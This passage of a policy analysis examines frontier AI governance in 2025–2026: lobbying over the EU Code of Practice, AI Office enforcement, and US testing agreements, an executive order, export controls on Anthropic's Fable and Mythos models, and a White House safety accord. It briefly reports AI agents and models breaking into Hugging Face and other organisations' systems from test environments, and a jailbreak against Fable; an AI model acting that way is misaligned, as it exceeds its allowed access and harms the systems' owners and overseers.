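*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), co-written by former Commission director Paul Nemitz, made the more serious charge that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that after publication several members of the European Parliament also asked why most providers had reportedly received the full final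 draft when the Parliament had not been consulted. If true, the charge matters more than the workshops. Drafters have good reason to ask developers privately whether a test is feasible, but much less reason to let only one side check the final wording.

The consultants who supported the AI Office also had ties to developers. Wavestone, which led the group, won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants reviewed or summarised some of the written comments, but its investigation produced no example of a slanted summary.

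The Commission did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's questions before publication. When the final Code appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that stakeholders had "co-designed" it and that it met their needs. Her statement did not address the complaint about unequal access. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter's drafters acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

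Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some observers outside industry praised the process as inclusive but found that its speed and technical difficulty kept people from taking part.

### How far lobbying explains the changes

The best evidence of company influence is the change on discrimination, which the drafters made after two companies had requested it in the same words. But other pressures could also have weakened the drafts. The drafters had to stay within an Act that gives developers some freedom over how they test. Euronews (2025) reports that the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google criticised the Code, Virkkunen had promised that it would not create "any extra burden".

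Readers can infer even less from passages that stayed the same, because the drafters warned in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that they might not have reached some of them yet. Counting each side's successes is also misleading, because a lobbyist may ask for more than a company expects to get.

Nemitz and Oueslati offer a plausible explanation of how companies gained influence without winning the technical argument. Some officials treated signatures from large companies as the measure of the Code's success, so a company could demand changes by threatening not to sign. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that without those signatures the Code would be "a joke". Oueslati also co-wrote the article arguing for compulsory outside assessment, so the two articles are not independent. Corporate Europe Observatory did its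 own interviews and obtained confidential papers, though it campaigns against corporate lobbying.

Unlike a US agency, the Code's drafters had no duty to respond publicly to significant comments, so outsiders can see what changed but often have to guess why. A regulator working this closely with companies could avoid much of the suspicion by publishing a short reason for each major change and sending every participant the same draft on the same day.

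### Industry's objections to the final text

Industry groups had mixed reactions to the final Code. CCIA called it overly prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act, but accepted that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures. The German association Bitkom (2025) found the text simpler and closer to the law than early drafts, but still wanted less bureaucracy and clearer testing duties. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, was more positive and praised the added flexibility and closer fit with the Act (quoted in Agence Europe, *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025).

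The Commission answers that the Code adds no obligations, because it is voluntary and only explains how to meet duties already in the Act. This is legally correct, but signing is the easiest way to show compliance, so a demanding detail in the Code can still be expensive even if the Act would have allowed something simpler. A company's complaint about cost is strongest when it can name a cheaper method that would reduce the risk just as well, as the Act allows any developer to do.

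### An expert panel's view of relying on industry

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked specialists about the role of industry shortly before the drafting began (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey designed to bring out disagreements among experts. Of the 203 people they invited, 22 answered the first round in April and May 2024, and 19 answered the second, which ended in June.

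In the second round, participants rated how important six features were for keeping EU regulation up to date as AI changes, on a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). Standardisation with industry came fifth, with an average of 3.56. Resources for enforcement came first, with 4.44.

Another question asked whether EU policy should "continue to rely on industry self-regulation" through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. This time, 1 meant strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement. The average was 1.95, and 80% disagreed. (The published percentages fit 20 answers, not 19, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.)

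The two averages measure different things, so the gap between them is not meaningful. They indicate mild support for writing standards with industry and firm opposition to relying on industry to regulate itself. These views are compatible, since an expert could want companies to contribute their knowledge and a public authority to make and enforce the decisions.

The panel was small, and only one person in the second round came from industry. The question on self-regulation also combined three instruments, so the answers cannot show what the experts thought of codes in particular. The experts answered before the Code was drafted, so they were not judging its contents.

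### Who signed and who refused

Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Anthropic but no Chinese developer of frontier models. The total is weak evidence about safety because the safety chapter applies to only a few of these companies.

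Google signed the Code with reservations about its effect on European competitiveness. Meta refused. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision on 18 July 2025 and called the Code overreach, according to Brussels Signal's *Unlike Meta, Google signs EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). Nemitz and Oueslati say Meta had already announced its refusal in February, months before the text was final. If so, last-minute concessions on safety may never have had much chance of persuading it to sign.

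xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an overreach, as The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports. This fits what a non-profit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory, that companies had resisted outside evaluation but had fought much harder over copyright. For at least one major developer, the safety commitments were the acceptable part.

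The Commission and the board of member states confirmed that the Code was adequate. Signatories set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. The Office promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith during the first year, even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

Meta therefore has to prove by other means that it meets all its obligations, while xAI has to do so only for transparency and copyright. Nemitz and Oueslati suggested in 2025 that the Commission could make the Code the official measure of compliance even without the companies' signatures, but the 2026 amendment removed the power the Commission would have used.

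### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The grace period ended on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, which also runs channels for complaints and whistleblowers (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*).

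Before the AI Act's new enforcement powers took effect, a Commission official promised "constructive dialogue" with developers. Researchers and civil society groups feared this would mean delay. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organise a letter to the Commission, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few developers of the most capable models rather than wait for a major incident. Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

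The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. They went to two groups:

- Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named them.
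- More than 30 companies had to explain their copyright compliance and supply summaries of their training data. They had neither published the summaries nor joined the Office's informal talks.

The Office therefore asked early about outside evaluation, the duty that companies had tried hardest to make optional. It chose the second group because of missing documents and a lack of contact, and Mondaq does not mention whether any of them had signed the Code. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself. In November, the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These are early steps in an investigation, and it is too soon to know whether the Office will penalise a developer that follows the Code poorly.

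Political pressure could affect that decision, since most of the developers the safety chapter covers are American. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate competition law in the summer of 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences.

### What companies want to change

Borak reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic were requesting industry-led standards by September 2026. These standards could return to companies some of the decisions that the independent drafters made in 2025, such as whether to test for manipulation. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns that industry's part in writing codes and standards could weaken the limits on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It still credits the Code with extensive demands on misuse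 and cybersecurity, an area the Act itself gives little attention.

The AI Office has to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. By then it could have the evidence both sides lacked during drafting. It can ask signatories how often they failed to find an outside evaluator, how often they claimed that a model was comparably safe, and what outside evaluators found that the companies' own staff had missed. Companies will have a better case for narrowing the duty if outsiders rarely find anything new, but the Office should narrow the exemptions if they often do.

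## Relying on agreements and pledges: the United States in 2026

The EU's drafting process at least produced a public text that the AI Office can hold signatories to. In 2026 the US federal government had no frontier AI statute and issued no general rule for developers. Instead it relied on testing agreements, an executive order, export controls, private requests and a signed pledge. Through these it tested unreleased models, slowed a major launch, forced two models off the market for nearly three weeks and got six companies to promise outside audits.

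Four questions help in judging these instruments: who wrote the content, what proof the government needed, who can verify that a company complies, and what happens if it does not.

### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI, the federal testing unit inside NIST, has agreements with five developers, the first of which were OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, and CAISI had already renegotiated the older agreements to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary.

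The agreements provide for testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. Staff from other agencies can take part, including in classified settings, and a group of government experts on AI and national security gives regular feedback. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, often using models with weakened safeguards, which let testers measure what the models could do as well as what they refused to do.

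The government may be relying less on the companies' own explanations. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official recalls that earlier tests involved "a lot of hand holding" from developers, who explained what they expected a model to do, but that agencies now felt ready to examine a model themselves. This matters because testers who rely on a developer's description tend to look for the dangers the developer already knows about.

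The public learns much less. NIST's May announcement gives the number of evaluations but no results. Cybersecurity Dive found it unclear which testing standards CAISI would use, and quoted Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, who said the centre must publish "what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with". The earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed the May announcement from its website by 21 May.

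The agreements are a good way for officials to learn about models, but a developer could ignore a worrying result without penalty.

### The June executive order

President Trump had planned to sign an order on AI testing on 21 May. One draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before launch, while some companies preferred about 14. Trump postponed the signing hours before the ceremony. He did not want to do anything to "get in the way" of the American lead over China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls off AI executive order* (2026).

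Accounts differ on who influenced Trump's decision. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, each spoke to him shortly beforehand. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, replied that the two men spoke to Trump only after the decision. Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review could become mandatory.

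Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* describes it as almost identical to the leaked draft, except that the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30, about four-fifths of the way from the government's 90 to the companies' 14. The companies' influence may not explain the whole change, since Trump had objections of his own and officials may have chosen 90 as an opening offer. Executive orders do not go through public comment as binding agency rules do, so outsiders cannot tell which arguments led to the shorter period.

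The order's text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can:

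- ask whether a model it is building is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model; and
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The threshold depends only on cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

Under section 3(c), nothing in these provisions authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The administration gave up little with this concession because, as Just Security points out, it could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a supporting statute, and the order cites none.

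The Congressional Research Service identified three ways the framework could miss a danger. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the problem.

Agencies reportedly completed the framework in early August, but the administration kept it secret. Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview that other companies received, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition from the left and right called on the administration to publish the framework. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, which models it covers, who has access to it and whether a participating company may still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK AI Security Institute,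 which had helped test one of Anthropic's models before its release that June.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

That model was Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had advanced hacking abilities, only to selected users. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

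Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had received only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The method essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

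The government's account is much shorter. A White House official told Politico anonymously that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate before turning to export controls.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, and officials may have had evidence they could not share. But to justify the action, the government needed some reason to think that Fable gave attackers help they could not get elsewhere, and it published none. Anthropic also argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because nobody knows how to build perfect safeguards. This is a good argument against recalling every model that someone can jailbreak, but it is weaker for a model far more capable than its rivals, because the same flaw would give attackers more help.

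The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos remained limited to approved US organisations. These terms amount to a safety standard for one company. The department often explains export restrictions publicly in the Federal Register, but according to the Atlantic Council it negotiated this agreement in private, so other developers cannot tell what would keep their own models on the market.

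### GPT-5.6 and the argument that this is licensing

On 26 June, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. It did so at the government's request and told the government who the partners were. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did not want such a process to become "the long-term default" but considered it the best way to reach wider availability. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

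Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the programme is "voluntary" only in name. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but says the government now influences what standards a model must meet, who receives it early and when the public can use it. He adds that, after the action against Anthropic, every developer knows what may happen if it refuses a request.

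The Center is left-leaning and strongly opposed to the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion on this point. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a similar intervention over access to Mythos before the June order, when the White House also had no specific authority to block a release and no stated threshold for doing so.

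The argument is persuasive for GPT-5.6, where the company wanted an open launch and waited twelve days for approval. The claim that every later release needs permission is less certain, because two cases do not establish a general practice.

The comparison with licensing also makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it was. A licence normally has written conditions, a way to appeal and some protection for a company that meets the conditions. Anthropic worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch and still lost the right to offer Fable. A developer could therefore face the delay of a licensing system without getting the certainty.

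Conner also fears favouritism. For example, a president could give the latest model to his own party before an election and deny it to the other party, and nobody outside would know. He does not allege that this has happened. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process. The main dispute is therefore about how the government should use such a power, more than whether it should have one.

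### The draft order that stalled

Complaints about these restrictions led the White House to consider a more permanent system, according to *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (PYMNTS, 2026). By August, officials were circulating a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) describes the organisation as a public-private body to supervise model releases.

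Such a body could have replaced improvised negotiations with a regular test, but Stan reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Officials were already divided in May, when some wanted to test models for security risks and others feared that testing would slow developers down. According to Görgen, spy agencies and the Commerce Department were also competing for control of the tests.

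Even if signed, the order would probably have created only a voluntary body at first, because FINRA, the model for the plan, gets its power to punish from Congress. After the draft stalled, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turned to a standards body of their own.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to the Hindustan Times, others attended without signing, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but made no promise under the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but have no testing agreement with CAISI.

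The accord describes four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
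2. **An internal team.** The team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider independently assesses whether the same systems work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

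The promise about hacking was a response to recent failures. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems from test environments. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

#### How firm the promises are

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign deals for security risks, examined the accord's wording. The law requires the committee's own agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord says its signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and the official objected that nobody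 can prove such a statement false. The word "will" appears only in the promise to meet regularly and develop standards.

The criticism is fair but incomplete. Near the end of the accord, the signatories also declare that each company is "committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. The larger problem is that the promised action is vague. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord contains no penalties, no supervising agency and no technical standard for the auditors to apply. A company could adopt weak controls and truthfully report that they were working as intended.

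#### The December milestones

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set the first deadlines. CNA (2026) quotes the deadlines from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

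These dates give outsiders something definite to check. In January, for example, anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. But an auditor hired in December may have to wait another month for the standards it will audit against, and the companies will decide how demanding those standards are. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a licensed verifier would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate.

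No one had to prove that the four layers reduce risk before the companies agreed to them. Not requiring proof is reasonable for an internal team or a board committee, which costs a large developer little, but it is less reassuring if officials later treat a clean audit as proof that a model is safe.

### Whether the FTC could punish a broken pledge

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to make parts of it legally binding, because federal law prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and if it matters to their decisions. According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, this is a real means of enforcement because the companies made their promises in public.

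The strength of a case would depend on what the company had promised. If it told customers in January that an outside auditor was checking its controls when it had hired nobody, the FTC would have a simple fact to prove. If it had an auditor but few safeguards, the FTC would have to show that its controls were not "robust", a word the accord does not define. A developer that announced it was leaving the accord before it dropped the controls would probably not be engaging in deception, because the law does not forbid a change of policy.

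Punishment could also take years. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It has to obtain an order against the company, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2012, for example, Facebook accepted an order after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises. The company, now Meta, agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

The FTC is already investigating several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, reported the investigation one day after the accord was signed, so companies had had little time to break their promises and the investigation is not a test of the accord.

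The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, would decide whether to act on a breach of the pledge, but he is also a vice chair of the White House task force that is implementing it. His predecessor, Lina Khan, warned people to take the investigation with "a huge grain of salt", because Ferguson has said that Trump alone decides what the agency does (ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026)).

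Private lawsuits offer another route. Cato suggests that a court might eventually treat the four layers as the normal standard of care, even for a developer that never signed. That would strengthen a victim's argument that a company without an outside auditor had been negligent, but someone would have to be harmed and sue first.

### What the government gained and what it gave up

| Instrument | Who wrote the content | Proof the government needed | Who can verify compliance | What follows a breach |
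|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI and each developer | None, because developers consent to the tests | CAISI and other agencies that take part | CAISI has no power to punish |
| June order and framework | Federal agencies, after talks with developers | A result above a classified cyber threshold, for a model to be covered | The NSA and other agencies | No penalty in the order |
| Export controls on Anthropic | The Commerce Department, which then negotiated terms | No public standard | The Commerce Department | Penalties under export law, or new restrictions |
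| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | The government made the request and OpenAI carried it out | None made public | The government, which knew who the partners were | No stated penalty, but export controls were a threat |
| Draft order on a standards body | Administration officials | Never settled | The proposed body | Strong penalties would have needed a statute |
| White House accord | The signatories, who will also write the detailed standards | None | Auditors the companies choose, and their boards | Possibly an FTC case |

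The government gave the least explanation for its most forceful action. It made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours and published no finding. The accord is public but has no penalties of its own.

#### The case for speed and flexibility

Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April. CAISI had signed three new agreements by early May, and agencies had a review framework by August. The EU's Code of Practice took a year to draft, and the Commission could not impose fines for another year. If a new model can find serious flaws in the software that banks and hospitals use, a government that can examine the model within weeks has an advantage.

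Agreements are also easy to change. NIST says it drafted CAISI's agreements to be flexible enough to allow quick responses to advances in AI. Cato makes a similar case for the accord, which lets developers choose their own auditors and methods instead of following a rule that may soon be obsolete. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents stronger cybersecurity and continued American leadership in AI as goals that belong together.

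The advantage is greatest for testing, where officials mainly need access and goodwill. It is smaller for restrictions on releases, because developers plan launches months ahead and cannot plan around criteria they have not seen. RANE warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, which Trump had wanted to avoid in May.

#### The case against secrecy and weak enforcement

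The Atlantic Council accepts that parts of the government's testing may have to stay secret, but argues that the criteria for restricting a model should be public. It says the criteria should cover which abilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal.

The same article recommends that CAISI carry out safety reviews and that the Commerce Department restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, so the time limit would not have affected it, but a written finding would have let Anthropic answer specific claims instead of a verbal summary.

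CAISI's new role could also lead companies to stop sharing information with its testers, if what they disclose could result in a ban. The Atlantic Council therefore advises that the threshold for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer. Testing agreements work partly because CAISI cannot punish anyone. If the government gives CAISI more influence over enforcement, it may need to legally require the disclosures that companies now make voluntarily.

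A president can easily revoke measures that took only a president to create. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to share safety test results with the government, and Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office. The companies that signed the accord could leave it just as quickly.

### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. The election did not change CAISI's agreements, the June order, the accord or the Commerce Department's export-control powers.

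The new Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and subpoena the secret framework and the evidence against Fable, and members can read classified material in closed sessions. Conner had already urged the next Congress to investigate if the current one would not. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new majority's agenda. Passing a new law will be harder, because Trump can veto it and Democrats would need Republican votes to override him.

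*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal circulated after the elections, would reverse much of the accord's approach. Within six months, federal agencies would define and publish hazard levels for AI, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Each level would require its own safeguards, and independent examiners working inside the companies would check them. Developers would still supply much of the knowledge, but they would no longer decide which models are dangerous.

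## Why regulators tend to adopt practices that already exist

Most American attempts to take safety decisions away from frontier developers have failed so far. CSIS compared six state bills and found that the most demanding ones stalled, while milder ones that matched what companies already did became law. Legislators can have good reasons to copy an existing practice, but they can also show status quo preference, which means favoring an existing arrangement more than its merits justify.

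### Good reasons to keep a practice

Companies that already follow a practice have paid to set it up and found its obvious faults. They know what the regulator will ask for, and most will comply because they would have done the same anyway. Officials can also compare this year's results with last year's.

These advantages can outweigh a better design. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an existing cyber test catches 70% of dangerous models, and that developers already run it on 95% of frontier models. A new test catches 85%, but developers could run it on only 60% of models in its first year. The share of dangerous models caught that year would be:

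- existing test: 0.95 × 0.70 = 67%
- new test: 0.60 × 0.85 = 51%

The regulator should keep the old test for now and switch once developers can run the new one on 95% of models, when it would catch 81%. An official who still requires the old test in the third year, and has never asked how many developers could run the new one, is showing status quo preference. Officials can check for this by imagining that both tests had appeared on the same day and cost the same to adopt. If they would then choose the new one, only the cost of switching can justify keeping the old one, and that cost usually falls with time.

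### How the preference arises

Officials expect more blame for a visible change than for leaving things alone. A developer can calculate the sales it lost because a new rule delayed a harmless model. If an existing test misses a danger, it is hard to prove that another test would have caught it, and the official can say that the whole industry used the existing one.

Reopening a settled policy also takes a lot of work. A review in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010), which is written for scholars of legislatures, explains that an existing policy is usually a balance that competing groups reached through earlier bargaining. An official who tries to improve one clause may have to defend all the others again.

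Procedure can add years to a new rule, though scholars dispute how often. Organisations also absorb new ideas more easily when the ideas fit what their staff already do. The best evidence for this comes from American city governments.

### What cities did with the results of their own trials

In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2023), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019. The cities worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British group that applies psychology to public services. Each trial tested a small change to a letter or email. In one, a city sent some people with unpaid traffic fines a simplified letter and others the usual one, then counted how many paid within three months. On average, the changes increased the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points,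 from a base of about 15%.

From March 2021, the researchers contacted every department involved and asked whether it still used the tested wording. Cities had adopted it after 27% of the trials.

| Comparison between trials | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| Clear positive result / weak positive result / negative result | 30% / 25% / 25% |
| Largest third of effects / smallest third | 38% / 17% |
| City's contact person still employed there / had left | 33% / 19% |
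| City already sent the letter or email / sent it only for the trial | 67% (14 of 21) / 12% (6 of 52) |

The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption, and even the gap in adoption between large and small effects could be due to chance. The most important factor was whether the city had already been sending the communication. This made a difference of 55 percentage points, compared with the 11 that researchers and behavioural specialists had forecast.

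DellaVigna and colleagues tested other explanations. Printing costs cannot explain the gap, because it was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. Differences between well-run and badly run cities cannot explain it either, because the same gap appeared within cities. They concluded that the main cause was organisational inertia. A department with an existing letter only had to change the wording, while a department without one needed somebody to decide to send the letter again. When departments without an existing letter failed to adopt the new wording, it was because they had stopped sending anything.

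Because of this inertia, the cities achieved about a third of the 2.7 percentage point average improvement they would have seen if they had adopted every effective change. When the researchers asked city staff what would help most, the staff chose priority from their leaders over money or training. They ranked stronger evidence and simple reminders last.

Which letters already existed was not random. A department may have been sending a letter because it cared more about that problem, which would also make it more likely to keep an improvement. The gap barely changed when the researchers controlled for other features of the trials, but they could not measure everything officials believed.

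### How often federal policy stays the same

*Lobbying and Policy Change*, by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, follows 98 issues on which groups lobbied the US federal government between 1999 and 2002. Policy was unchanged on almost seven in ten of these issues after two years and on about six in ten after four. Advocates of change outnumbered defenders of existing policy and lobbied harder, but mostly failed. Over the four years, large policy changes were more than twice as common as small ones.

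One reason is that officials have limited attention, according to a review from the Cato Institute. They hear more arguments for change than they can act on, so defenders of the current policy often do not need to respond.

Richer coalitions were not much more successful than poorer ones. Money may still matter, because existing policy may already reflect the influence of groups that were powerful when governments made it. An official who leaves such a policy alone is therefore not being neutral.

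The figures measure how long policies last and don't show that officials irrationally preferred them. Some of the proposals were probably bad. Four years is also a short time, as the Progressive Policy Institute points out, and change became more likely over longer periods.

### Does procedure slow American rules?

In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that American rulemaking had "ossified". He wrote that agencies had to do so many analyses, and prepare so carefully for court, that they delayed rules, abandoned them or never started them, and that some turned to less open ways of making policy. He mainly blamed judges for demanding detailed reasons, a practice the Supreme Court endorsed in the *State Farm* case on car safety.

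*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) used rules that the US Department of the Interior proposed and issued between 1950 and 1990 to compare the years before 1976 with the years after, when ossification had supposedly set in. The department still issued many rules, most of them within a year of the proposal and the great majority within two. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedure might even speed rules up at first. *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) also cites a 1992 study of 150 environmental rules, which found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

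Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied on behalf of McGarity's side. He made two strong points:

1. The Interior study started the clock when the department published a proposal. A study of 90 rules at the Environmental Protection Agency found that the agency spent an average of 4 years preparing its proposals and only 1.5 years turning them into final rules.
2. Most of the 2,718 Interior rules were routine. Ossification mainly affects the hundred or so rules each year that have large economic effects, and an average over thousands of minor rules conceals this.

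Pierce was less convincing when he applied the environmental agency's ratio to the Interior rules and suggested that most of them really took six to eight years. By his own account, agencies can issue routine rules quickly, and nobody had systematically studied how long the most important rules take.

The debate has continued at state level. In *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, Yackee and Yackee (2025) surveyed 1,460 agency leaders in all 50 states and concluded that fears about procedure may be exaggerated. The survey relies on officials' reports about their own agencies. Together, the studies suggest that procedure does not slow ordinary rules much, but they don't show whether it slows rules that rich companies are ready to fight in court.

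### How far these findings apply to AI

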